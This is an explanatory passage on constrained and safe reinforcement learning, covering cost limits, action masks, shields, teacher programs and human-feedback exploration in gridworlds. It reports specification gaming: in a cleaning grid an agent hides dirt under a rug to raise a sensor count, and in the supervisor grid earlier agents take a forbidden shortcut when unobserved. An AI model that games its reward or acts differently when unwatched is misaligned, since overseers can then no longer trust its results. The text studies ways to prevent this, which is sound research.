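In the cleaning gridworld, the designer wants to prohibit an act, hiding dirt, rather than entry into a cell. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a five-by-five board with four dirty cells and a bin. The agent can move, vacuum up dirt or cover it with a rug. It can carry only one unit of dirt at a time and must dispose of it at the bin.

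A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, and the agent's reward is the change in this count. Osei calls this the proxy reward because it stands in for what the designer wants. The true reward, which the agent never receives, is the number of units delivered to the bin. Covering dirt raises the sensor count as much as picking it up does, and takes less work than a trip to the bin.

Osei first checked this with two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt it reached got the maximum sensor count of 24 and delivered nothing. The honest policy averaged 23.9 on the sensor and delivered 3.6 units.

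Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, for 500 episodes on a single layout. The agent received a small extra reward for moving towards dirt or, when carrying some, towards the bin. The true reward stayed near zero throughout training. Under the final policy, the agent visited two cells and delivered no dirt.

To fix this, Osei added a cost of 1 each time the agent covers dirt, and a cost of 1 if the episode ends while it is still carrying some. λ was fixed at 2, so covering a cell gained one point and lost two. The final policies of the two agents compare as follows:

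| | Sensor reward only | With the cost signal |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

The second agent stopped hiding dirt but cleaned only half of it. Its cost of 1 must come from a unit that it picked up and never delivered, although Osei describes the policy as free of such behaviour. The first agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The sensor count rose from 20 to 23, so three cells stopped looking dirty, but Osei accounts for only two.

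Osei also proved that in every episode

```
increase in sensor count  =  units delivered  +  total cost
```

Each unit of dirt that leaves the sensor's view adds 1 to the left side. A unit that the agent delivers also adds 1 to the deliveries, and a unit that it covers or is still carrying at the end adds 1 to the cost. For the second agent, this gives 3 = 2 + 1. If the designer could cap the cost at K in every episode, the number of deliveries would always be at least the sensor increase minus K, not just on average. The cap would not make the agent deliver dirt, though, since an agent that does nothing has no cost.

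The sensor increase minus the cost is the number of deliveries, so with λ at 1, the agent would in effect be learning from the true reward. To compute the cost, the designer has to detect every covered cell and every undelivered load, and a designer who can do that could have rewarded deliveries directly. The experiment does not address the harder case, in which the designer doesn't know how the agent is cheating or can't detect it.

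It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the cost signal. The second agent trained for 300 more episodes, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations and the agent's true reward fell back towards the first agent's, so the demonstrations were probably essential for learning to deliver.

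Osei used a fixed λ and no limit d, so the experiment tested a penalty rather than a limit on accumulated cost. Adjusting λ during training, enforcing a hard cap and trying other layouts remain for future work.

### A noisy grid with a budget of 5

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, did adjust λ during training. Their agent moves through one, two or three rooms, and the length of each step varies at random. It receives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for each step, and an episode ends after 1,000 steps if the agent has not arrived. Each step that ends inside a marked area has a cost of 1, and the limit on total cost is 5 per episode.

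The SafeDSR method has the agent learn about movement separately from costs. The agent learns a successor representation, which estimates how often it will visit each state after taking a given action, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these estimates by each state's reward or cost and adding up the results gives the expected total reward Q and the expected total cost K. The agent then chooses the action with the highest Q − λK. If the marked area moves, the agent can update the costs without relearning how to move around the grid.

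They compared it with SafeDQN, which learns a single value for reward and cost combined, and with 11 existing algorithms. The main measure was the number of training episodes in which the agent reached the goal with a cost of 5 or less. These are the results for five of the methods after 500,000 steps, averaged over the middle half of ten runs:

| Method | One room | Two rooms | Three rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
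| SafeDSR | 3,792 | 2,138 | 682 |
| SafeDQN | 8,164 | 98 | 0 |
| TRPO with Stooke's controller | 6,899 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with Stooke's controller | 5,767 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with the ordinary update | 1,012 | 4 | 0 |

PPO, like TRPO, is a widely used learning algorithm. With two rooms, the existing methods failed in opposite ways. PPO with the ordinary update reached the goal about 10,000 times, but its average cost at the end of training was about 37, over seven times the limit. TRPO with Stooke's controller ended with no cost, but it avoided the marked areas so thoroughly that it reached the goal only about 15 times during training.

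Girstl and colleagues suspect that many of these methods did badly because they explored poorly. SafeDSR and SafeDQN kept choosing a random action 25 per cent of the time, which made it easier to find a way around. Girstl and colleagues also tuned SafeDSR for this work but left the existing algorithms at their default settings. The comparison between SafeDSR and SafeDQN is fairer because both explored in the same way. They report that SafeDQN did much better with two rooms when they trained it for longer.

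With three rooms, SafeDSR did not reliably stay within the limit. Its average cost at the end of training was 5.8 over the middle half of the runs and 26 over all ten. The average over all ten is more relevant, because the limit is on expected cost, which includes the bad runs.

In a further test, they moved the marked areas after training, in one case swapping the permitted and marked parts of the room. SafeDSR adapted and found a route to the goal each time. This would be useful for a norm-like constraint when the rule changes but the building stays the same.

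### Violations that a cost limit allows

A limit of 0.1 on the average cost lets the agent enter X in one episode out of ten, even though the rule is never to enter X. An average also doesn't show how the violations are spread across episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training for a simulated car that has to reach a goal. TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier had an average cost of about 17 per episode, but in the worst tenth of episodes the cost was 51 or more. The paper's own method, which aims to keep every episode within the limit, had no cost in at least 99 per cent of episodes and scored almost as well on the task. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* pursues the same aim by including the cost so far in the agent's state and penalising any episode that goes over the limit.

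The Lagrangian method also doesn't prevent violations during training. In the worked example, λ starts at 0 and the agent goes through X in each of the first five rounds. If a round lasts 100 episodes, the agent commits 500 violations before its first detour. Starting λ above 4 would help, but an agent that doesn't yet know where X is would still enter it while exploring.

Cost limits make sense when some violations are tolerable or unavoidable. If X is a wet floor that someone has to mop again after each crossing, one crossing in ten episodes may be acceptable. On a slippery grid where every route to G passes next to X, any agent that reaches G risks sliding into X. A limit of zero then rules out every policy that reaches G, while a slightly higher limit may allow a good one.

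Allowing some slack also makes learning easier. Wei and colleagues calculated how much data an algorithm needs from a simulator to find a nearly optimal policy. If the policy must satisfy the limit exactly, rather than within a small tolerance, the amount grows by a factor of roughly 1/ζ², where ζ is the margin by which the safest policy satisfies the limit. The factor is about 100 for a margin of 0.1 and about 10,000 for a margin of 0.01. A limit of zero violations leaves no margin, so their guarantee for exact satisfaction does not cover it.

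## Forbidden moves: blocking violations before they happen

With a penalty or a cost limit, the agent can still enter X, and often does while learning. The designer can instead put a filter between the agent and the environment to check each move and reject or replace any that would break the rule. The task reward can stay the same. On the example grid, the filter only has to block the two moves into X, and the agent never enters X, even in its first episode.

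### Action masking

An action mask removes forbidden moves from the agent's options before it chooses. In many agents, a neural network scores each action, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the score. Huang and Ontañón (2020) explain in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the mask replaces a forbidden action's score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, which makes the action's probability practically zero.

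Suppose all four moves at (2,1) have the same score, so each has a probability of 0.25. With "right" masked, the other three have a probability of 0.33 each. The mask also affects learning. If the agent moves up and gets a return of 1, a policy-gradient algorithm, which raises the scores of actions that led to high returns, changes the scores in these proportions:

| | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
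| Without a mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With a mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |

The masked action's score does not change, so the agent learns nothing about it.

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in a simplified strategy game where a worker harvests resources. Most commands available to the agent were invalid, such as orders to a square with no unit on it. A random choice of unit was valid one time in eight on the smallest map and about one time in 300 on the largest. Masked agents reached a return of 40 on all four maps. With the best of four penalty settings, penalised agents also reached 40 on the smallest map, but no more than 1 on the others. With a penalty of 1 per invalid command, they scored 0 even on the smallest map, apparently because the penalty discouraged them from exploring. The gap would probably be much smaller on the example grid, where a penalised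 agent has only two moves to avoid.

### Shields computed from a rule and a model

Someone has to work out which moves to mask. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, automated this step. They call their filter a shield, and they compute it before training from a model of the environment and a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The rule for the example grid would be

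```
always  not (agent at X)
```

The computation has five steps:

1. Translate the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of whether the agent has broken the rule.
2. Write a model of the environment. It can be coarse, but it must allow for everything that could really happen.
3. Combine the two into a game. The environment chooses what happens, the agent chooses its moves, and the agent wins if it never breaks the rule.
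4. Find every state from which the agent can win whatever the environment does.
5. Allow only the moves that are certain to lead to another such state.

If the patch of ice described earlier is at (2,1), the agent cannot win from there. The shield therefore blocks the moves onto the ice (right from A and down from (2,2)), as well as left from (4,1).

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow. Once the inlet valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres flow in per second. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

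The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe moves, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. In the second case, the agent can rank several moves by preference, and the shield carries out the first safe one.

They tested this on two grids, where a robot using Q-learning had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. The first grid was nine by nine and had four bombs, and the robot was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. A list of forbidden cells cannot express that rule, because whether the robot may stay depends on how long it has been there. In the second grid, which was fifteen by nine, the robot also had to avoid hitting another agent that circled the centre. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second.

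Only the unshielded robots broke the rules, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. On the first grid, a shielded robot reached the top score, but an unshielded robot with a large penalty for violations never did. On the second grid, only one robot found the best route. It submitted three moves at a time and was not punished when the shield corrected it. Shielded robots that submitted one move at a time, or that were punished for corrections, settled on worse routes.

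A shield also keeps the rule separate from the agent's training. *Follow the STARs* (2025) points out that methods that build the rule into training have to repeat that training whenever the rule changes, whereas a shield can treat an existing policy as a black box.

### Protocol programs

A teacher can also block moves as the agent attempts them. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) proposes a "protocol program" that controls everything that passes between the agent and the environment. The program can change the agent's actions, the states it observes and the rewards it receives. It has no access to the agent's internal workings, so the same program works with any learning algorithm.

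They illustrate this with a gridworld in which falling into lava carries a 200-point penalty. When the agent tries to step into lava, the program blocks the move, reports that the agent is still in the same cell, and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent receives no signal that anyone intervened, so to it the lava is like a wall with a penalty for walking into it. The program also records the move and blocks it automatically next time. After the agent has tried every catastrophic move once, the teacher can stop watching. On the example grid, that would take two interventions.

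A teacher who knows only roughly how good each action is can still remove bad ones. Suppose the teacher's estimates of the Q-values are off by at most β. If the program removes every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate, it never removes the best action, and every action it keeps has a true Q-value within 4β of the best action's.

Abel and colleagues state this as a limit on the agent's total loss, but their proof covers only a single move. Suppose β is 0.5, X is off limits and the teacher's estimates are exact. At (2,1), moving down into the edge of the board is 1 point worse than moving up, so the program allows it. An agent that keeps moving down loses a point each time and never reaches G.

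They ran two experiments in which a program, rather than a person, did the blocking. In a simple ball-catching game, they added a large negative reward for moving the paddle too fast. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected agent performed almost as well as a protected one, but its total return over that period was around five times worse. The second experiment used a ten-by-ten grid on which a taxi at (1,1) had to collect a passenger at (4,3) and take them to (2,2). The program rejected attempts to drop the passenger anywhere else and gave a reward of −0.01 for each. This improved the cumulative reward of a Q-learning agent. It helped even more with an R-MAX agent, which learns a model and plans with it, and which effectively solved the task after a few episodes.

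### What a rejected move teaches

Abel and colleagues' program attaches a negative reward to every rejected move. Many real systems just refuse the command, as when a cleaning robot turns away from an obstacle automatically. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, show why an agent learns little from this. If the rejected move earns nothing and leaves the agent in the same state, the agent can still take the best action on its next turn. In Q-learning, the value of the rejected move is therefore

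```
Q(s, rejected)  =  0  +  γ · max Q(s, a)
```

With a discount factor of 0.99, this is 99 per cent of the best action's value. A neural network that only approximates these values needs a lot of experience to distinguish the two, and the agent keeps trying the forbidden move in the meantime.

Their solution is to add a second training objective, the frontier loss, which applies whenever the value of a rejected action is too high. It pushes the values towards satisfying

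```
Q(s, rejected)  ≤  lowest Q(s, allowed)  −  m
```

The experiments used a margin m of 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent does not know in advance which actions a state allows, so a second network learns to predict this from past acceptances and rejections.

One experiment used a gridworld with five types of room, distinguished by colour. Only three of the agent's 15 actions worked in each type. A standard deep Q-network reached the exit about 20 per cent of the time, and often mastered one room only to repeat forbidden actions in the next. With the frontier loss, the agent made fewer forbidden attempts and learned a near-optimal policy. In a text game with three rooms and 46 possible commands, the standard agent succeeded in about half of its runs, and the frontier loss again improved the results. Seurin and colleagues did not include an agent that received a small penalty for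 each rejected action, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required the frontier loss.

On the example grid, what the agent learns about moving right from (2,1) depends on how the designer treats the blocked attempt. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the best alternative, moving up, has a value of −7.

| Treatment of the blocked move | Learned value of "right" |
|---|---|
| No effect | −8 |
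| No effect, with a reward of −200 | −207 |
| Frontier loss | pushed from −8 towards −9.1 |
| Replaced by "up", and credited with the result | −7 |
| Masked | none |

If the filter replaces "right" with "up" and the agent credits the result to "right", the two moves look equally good to it. Alshiekh and colleagues allow this because their filter, or "shield", makes the unsafe choice harmless, but the shield then has to stay in place. Punishing the agent for corrected moves doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them, so they keep the shield in that case too.

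In the benchmarks of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replacing unsafe actions worked better than masking them or shifting them to the nearest safe action. The survey leaves open whether a masked agent would learn better if it knew that the mask had reduced its options.

### Deleting actions after a bad experience

An agent can also build its own list of forbidden moves. In *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, Ameloot (2016) describes an algorithm called A-learning, which has no rewards, only aversive signals. The agent sees features of its situation, such as "in the bottom row", and starts with every combination of feature and action allowed. It then repeats these steps:

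1. Choose any action that at least one current feature still allows.
2. If an aversive signal follows, or the agent arrives in a state where no actions remain, delete that action for every feature of the state it came from, and restart the task.
3. Otherwise, continue from the new state.

If each cell has its own feature, the agent on the example grid can enter X at most twice, once from each side. If its only features are the rows, one step into X from (2,1) rules out moving right anywhere in the bottom row. The agent can still reach G by going along the top and down the right side.

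Because deletions are permanent and the number of combinations is finite, the list eventually stops changing. Ameloot proved that if any actions then remain in the start state, the agent avoids all aversive signals from that point on. Some are certain to remain if the task has a "strategy", his term for a set of feature-action combinations that includes a move in the start state, never causes an aversive signal and never leads to a state where the set offers no action. These conditions must hold wherever the features occur, even in states the agent would not normally visit.

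Ameloot also proved that a strategy exists for a family of grid tasks in which the agent must reach each target within a time limit, provided the limit is greater than the distance to any target. The agent's features are the remaining time and its position relative to the target. The only aversive signal is running out of time. Without an aversive signal, A-learning gives the agent no reason to go to G.

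Permanently deleting a move makes sense when the signal is always right. If a teacher says "bad" by mistake, the agent loses a harmless move forever, whereas a later reward could correct an ordinary Q-value.

### When the model is wrong

A shield is only as reliable as its model. If the model assumes a dry floor, the shield allows the agent to move up from (2,1), but on a wet floor the agent can slide right into X. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield counts the game as won once an observation contradicts the model, so it allows every move from then on. A designer could add a fallback, such as stopping the robot.

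If the model is vague, the shield also blocks safe moves. If the designer knows only that the prohibited cell is somewhere in the third column, the shield has to block the whole column, and the agent cannot reach the goal, G.

Abel and colleagues discuss similar limits for human teachers. If a car is slow, it can brake just before an obstacle, but if it is fast, the teacher has to recognise the danger much earlier. In large environments, a classifier would have to take over from the teacher, and it could prevent every catastrophe only if it recognised all catastrophic actions, including ones unlike those in its training data.

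### Removing the filter after training

Suppose all four moves at (2,1) start with a score of 0. Training with a mask raises the score of "up" to 3 and lowers "left" and "down" to −1.5, while "right" stays at 0. With the mask on, the agent moves up 98 per cent of the time. If the designer removes the mask, the agent moves right into X nearly 5 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as it moves left or down.

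Huang and Ontañón measured this effect in their strategy game. Without the mask, the trained agents' return fell from 40 to about 34 on the smallest map and about 17 on the two largest. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper drop in the dungeon game Craftax, where the best masked agent scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it.

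Training without a mask can discourage an action even where it is useful. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so what it learns in one state affects its behaviour in others. In Craftax, the "descend" action works only on a staircase. As unmasked agents learned that it was useless everywhere else, the probability that they would use it on a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. A penalty for moving right from (2,1) could similarly make an agent less likely to move right from (4,1), where that move leads to G.

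To address this, Zabounidis and colleagues train the agent with the mask while also teaching its network to predict which actions are valid. Using its own predictions in place of the mask, the agent then scored 43.2, about the same as an agent trained without a mask. The predictions were about 99 per cent accurate, which is enough to play the game well, but under a strict prohibition each remaining error could be a violation.

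### Does filtering reduce the return?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce an agent's performance, as many researchers have assumed it must. The paper defines a perfect filter as one that changes a move only if the move could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. If the agent starts inside this set and always acts through the filter, it never violates the constraint. If its learning algorithm also converges to an optimal policy, its return approaches that of the best safe policy.

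This works because a perfect filter blocks every unsafe behaviour and no safe one, so the best behaviour it allows is the best safe behaviour, which on the example grid is the detour. The theorem applies only if the filter is the same in training and in use, and it does not cover a filter that blocks too much, such as one that closes the whole third column.

Two approximate filters were tested on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. One filter simulated each proposed move, followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the move only if the car could then stop safely. With this filter, the car had no violations in five runs of each task. The other filter used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. Both filtered agents ended with returns at least as high as the unfiltered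 ones. The violation counts cover training on the task but not the earlier training that produced the filters.

### When the only route crosses X

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, which may not complete the task. That happens on the closed-off board, where the wall reaches the top:

```
row 3    .   .   #   .   .
row 2    .   .   #   .   .
row 1    A   .   X   .   G
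```

With the moves into X blocked, the agent stays among the six cells on the left forever. A penalised agent may pay to cross, depending on the size of the penalty p and on what it would lose by staying:

| Setting | The agent stays out of X if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| No discounting, no limit on moves | no finite value |
| No discounting, episode ends after 100 moves | 96 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 7.3 |
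| Discount factor of 0.9, and 50 points at the goal | 47.8 |

If X is a wet floor, crossing it and having someone mop again may be better than never reaching the goal. But if X is a private room and the prohibition is a side constraint, the agent should stay out, no matter how much it loses.

A shield computed from the rule "never enter X" would not reveal that no permitted route leads to G, because an agent that waits at A forever satisfies the rule. Ameloot's algorithm could reveal it if running out of time also produced an aversive signal. Every attempt would then end with that signal, and the agent would delete actions until it had none left at A. If the map is known, the designer can check for a permitted route before training. If there is none, someone has to decide whether to lift the prohibition or give up the task.

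## The island gridworld: exploring without entering the water

A filter can prevent every violation if someone has already worked out which moves to block. Otherwise the agent has to find out which cells are prohibited, and with ordinary trial and error it does this by entering them. The safe exploration problem is to learn the task with no violations, even in the first episode.

An agent cannot explore safely without extra information. If any unvisited cell might be prohibited and the agent has no way to tell which cells are safe, it can only stand still. Methods for safe exploration differ mainly in where they get this information, such as from a sensor, an assumption about the terrain or a person.

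### The island and its distance signal

Leike and colleagues included an eight-by-six grid for this problem in their set. A robot has to cross an island to reach a goal. It is not waterproof, so entering the water breaks it and ends the episode. At each step, the robot also receives its distance to the nearest water cell, counted as columns plus rows. It should reach the goal while keeping this distance above zero, even while learning. Researchers still use the island to test safe exploration, for example in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025).

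The distance signal is enough to solve the problem. On the example grid, an agent with such a sensor would get these readings for X:

```
row 3    4   3   2   3   4
row 2    3   2   #   2   3
row 1    2   1   X   1   2
```

One move changes the reading by at most 1, so any move from a cell with a reading of 2 or more is safe. On the outer detour, the reading never falls below 2. The agent can also locate X after one move. The reading of 2 at A means that at least one of the cells two moves away, (3,1), (2,2) and (1,3), is prohibited. If the agent moves up, the reading rises to 3. This rules out (2,2) and (1,3), which are both next to its new position, so X must be at (3,1).

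### The hidden performance function and the lava world

Each of the DeepMind grids has a hidden score, called its performance function, that measures how well the agent does what the designer wants. In the supervisor grid, this score differs from the visible reward, and Leike and colleagues call this mismatch a specification problem. On the island the two are identical, which makes it a robustness problem, meaning that the agent already has an incentive to behave as the designer wants but something makes this difficult. The agent has to fall into the water to discover the incentive to avoid it, so Leike and colleagues also counted the steps into water during training.

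The lava world is another robustness problem. The agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and after training the bridge moves up or down by one cell. The agent trains on only one layout, so it cannot learn from experience that the bridge can move. It could succeed by looking for the lava and steering around it, or by learning a route that stays as far from the lava as possible, which leaves some margin if the layout changes.

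Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal on the island, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither had a way to use the distance signal. In the changed lava world, Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

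These results date from 2017, and more recent agents learn much faster. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gave language-model agents an unexplained warning after each dangerous step. On five of the other DeepMind grids, most of the agents learned to behave safely within 5 to 15 episodes. But an agent still had to make a mistake to get a warning. Without the warnings, reviewing past episodes could make an agent's behaviour worse. In a boat race where the visible reward has a loophole, one model's median hidden score was 20 without review and −10 when it reviewed its episodes for reward alone.

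If the designer can tolerate a few violations, the agent can explore within a cost budget. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program that generates examples for the learner explores more when more of its budget remains, and avoids places where it has already incurred a cost. This approach would suit a wet floor better than an island where the robot breaks the first time it enters the water.

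### Growing a set of safe cells

An agent can explore without a teacher if it visits only cells that its earlier measurements show to be safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced an algorithm for this called SafeMDP. The agent knows where each move leads, but not which cells are safe. Each cell has a safety value, such as its height above the water, which must not fall below a threshold h. The agent can measure this value, with some error, for the cell it is in.

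The method also needs safety to change gradually. Between two cells at distance d, the safety value may differ by at most L · d, where L is a known constant. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from scattered measurements, gives each cell a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its safety value. The agent classifies a cell s as safe if some cell s′ in its current safe set satisfies

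```
l(s′)  −  L · d(s, s′)  ≥  h
```

Suppose a robot is walking down a beach where the height changes by at most 1 metre per cell, and it must stay at a height of 0 or above. For simplicity, assume its measurements are exact. At the first cell it measures a height of 3 metres, so the next three cells must be safe. At the fourth cell it measures 1.6, so the fifth is at least 0.6. At the fifth it measures 1.1, so the sixth is at least 0.1. At the sixth it measures 0.4, so the seventh could be as low as −0.6, and the robot stops there even if the seventh cell is in fact dry.

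The distance signal on the island fits the same formula with L and h both equal to 1. Under that formula, all the neighbouring cells count as safe when the reading is 2, and none do when it is 1.

A safe cell may still be a trap, like the patch of ice beside X. The agent therefore adds a cell to the set it may visit only if it can reach the cell from that set and get back through safe cells. The algorithm works as follows:

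1. Start with a small set of cells that are known to be safe and connected to each other.
2. Use the measurements so far to classify further cells as safe.
3. Of these, keep the ones that the agent can reach and return from.
4. Find the cells where a favourable measurement would make at least one more cell safe.
5. Go to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path, and measure there.
6. Repeat until no such cell has an uncertainty above a chosen tolerance.

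Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe cell and finds the whole area that it could safely explore, up to the tolerance. They tested the algorithm on a map of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep for the rover and a crater it could not leave. They also ran versions with parts of the method removed:

| Version | What the rover did |
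|---|---|
| Full algorithm | safely explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area |
| Without step 4 | stayed safe, but explored only a small part |
| Without the return condition | soon got stuck |
| Without the safety condition | crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | attempted an unsafe move |

The proof does not fully cover this experiment, because Turchetta and colleagues used narrower safety margins than the theorem requires and tuned the model to the terrain. The comparison still shows that the rover needed both the safety condition and the return condition.

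The return condition comes from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which defined safety as being able to get back. The paper proved that finding the best guaranteed-safe exploration policy is NP-hard, so its method searches only some of the safe policies. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extended SafeMDP's approach to robots that may skid. The robot must also be able to reach a new cell without any risk of slipping into an unsafe one on the way. The method assumes that the robot knows the probabilities of skidding.

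These methods suit physical hazards better than norms. The ground usually slopes down towards water, but the corridor just outside a private room is as permitted as the corridor ten metres away. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that safe exploration is impossible if safety can change abruptly and the agent has no prior knowledge of it. For norms, that knowledge usually has to come from a person.

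### Parenting: asking before acting

*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) proposes a four-part algorithm in which the agent asks a human "parent" before acting in unfamiliar places.

The first part, guidance, lets the parent intervene before the agent moves. The agent looks at the four neighbouring cells and counts how many times it has asked for help in such surroundings. If it has asked f times, it asks again with probability p^f, where p is a setting. With p at 0.5, it always asks the first time, then half the time, then a quarter of the time. With p at 0.99, it still asks about 90 per cent of the time after ten questions. When it asks, it proposes two moves drawn from its current policy. The parent can choose one, accept either or reject both. If the parent rejects both, the agent proposes two more. On the example grid, an agent at (2,1) might propose "right" and "up", and the parent would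 choose "up".

In familiar places, the agent acts without asking but sometimes records short clips of its behaviour. It later shows the parent two clips that begin in the same state with different moves, one following its current policy and the other exploring. The parent says which is better.

Both kinds of answer train the policy directly. The agent adjusts its policy so that the following ratio is close to 1 when the parent prefers move a to move b:

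```
π(a | s)  /  ( π(a | s) + π(b | s) )
```

Many other methods first infer a reward from such comparisons and then train the agent to maximise it. Frye and Feige object that the agent would keep trying dangerous actions while it learned. They also point out that comparisons between clips of equal length do not fully determine the reward, because adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves every comparison unchanged.

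The constant can change what the agent does. Suppose the inferred reward on the example grid is 1 for reaching G, −1 for entering X and 0 for everything else. The direct route then scores 0 and the detour scores 1. Subtracting 1 from every move fits the parent's answers equally well, but the direct route now scores −4 and the detour −7, so the agent takes the direct route through X.

### From short-sighted to long-sighted behaviour

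At first, the agent can only copy its parent's judgement about single moves. The fourth part, maturation, gradually lengthens the clips so that the agent can improve on that judgement. Longer clips help because a parent may not recognise a good move in isolation but can after seeing what follows.

The agent first learns a policy π₁ from clips of one move. It then learns π₂ from clips of two moves, choosing the first with π₂ and the second with π₁, then π₃ from clips of three moves, and so on. The last move in every clip comes from π₁ because the parent must see its benefit by the end of the clip. In chess, a parent who can look only one move ahead might otherwise reject the start of a winning combination.

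In their analysis, the parent judges a clip by its total advantage: the rewards in the clip, plus what the parent could earn afterwards, minus what the parent expected to earn from the start. If every answer is correct and every policy is fully trained before the clips get longer, the agent maximises

```
V₁(s)  =  max over moves of [ r + V_parent(s′) ]
V_T(s) =  max over moves of [ r + V_{T−1}(s′) ]
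```

Here s′ is the next state and V_parent is the value of continuing with the parent's policy. This is value iteration, a standard way to compute an optimal policy, so the agent can eventually outperform its parent.

Frye and Feige tested this in a garden where the agent waters dry plants. The parent habitually walked clockwise around the garden, watering about two plants in a ten-move episode. After 1,000 comparisons by this parent at each clip length from one to four, the agent's policy became nearly optimal. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent watered more than five plants, but only after Frye and Feige removed a bucket that would have let it cheat.

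### Parenting on the island

On the island, Frye and Feige trained each agent from scratch 1,000 times until it found the best route. The table gives the average number of times it entered the water and the average number of questions the parent answered:

| Method | Deaths | Questions before a move | Comparisons of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
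| Clips only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The agent with p at 0.99 needed about as many answers as the agent that learned only from clips, but it had less than 2 per cent as many deaths. The difference is mainly that it received the answers before it moved. The remaining deaths are possible because the agent sometimes acts without asking.

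The parent in these experiments was a program with access to the reward function, and it calculated every answer exactly. No people took part, so the results show how much correct input the method needs, but not whether people would provide it.

The method also did well on the supervisor grid, where earlier agents took the prohibited shortcut when the supervisor was away. Frye and Feige trained 100 agents with 50 answers each, all given while the supervisor was present. When they then removed the supervisor, none of the agents took the shortcut. The agents had received no feedback in the supervisor's absence, so they had never learned that the shortcut had no consequences then. Four of them walked into a wall, probably because the board looked different.

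### Preferences with reasons

When a parent prefers "up" to "right", the agent cannot tell from that preference alone whether "right" is forbidden or just slower. *How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022) lets the parent add a justification, which is a warning if at least one of the two moves is deadly. The training target for the preferred move is 1 with a warning and 0.75 without one.

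Parenting sets a target for the preferred move's share of the two moves' combined probability. For an ordinary preference the target is 0.75, which makes the preferred move three times as likely as the other. For a warning the target is 1, which works almost like a block because training pushes the probability of the other move towards zero.

After a warning, the agent also asks about other moves it could have made from the same cell, to map the danger faster. On a modified version of the island, the results over 1,000 simulated runs were as follows:

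| Method | Average deaths | Questions before a move |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting | 0.07 | 26 |
| With justifications | 0.04 | 31 |
| With justifications and extra questions about other moves | 0.02 | 26 |

A death rate of 0.02 means about one death in 50 training runs. Kazantzidis and colleagues also asked eight people to train a small wheeled robot on a physical copy of the grid. The training took about five minutes on average, so people can answer such questions at a practical speed.

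A later version of the method moves the exploration into a learned simulator. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested it in a car-racing game where the car should stay off the grass. The method has four steps:

1. Train a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, on recordings of past driving.
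2. Have a person drive inside this simulated world for about five minutes, deliberately making some mistakes.
3. Show the person pairs of short clips from these drives. The person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. A reward model learns from the answers.
4. In the actual game, have the car plan ahead with the world model and choose the actions with the highest predicted reward.

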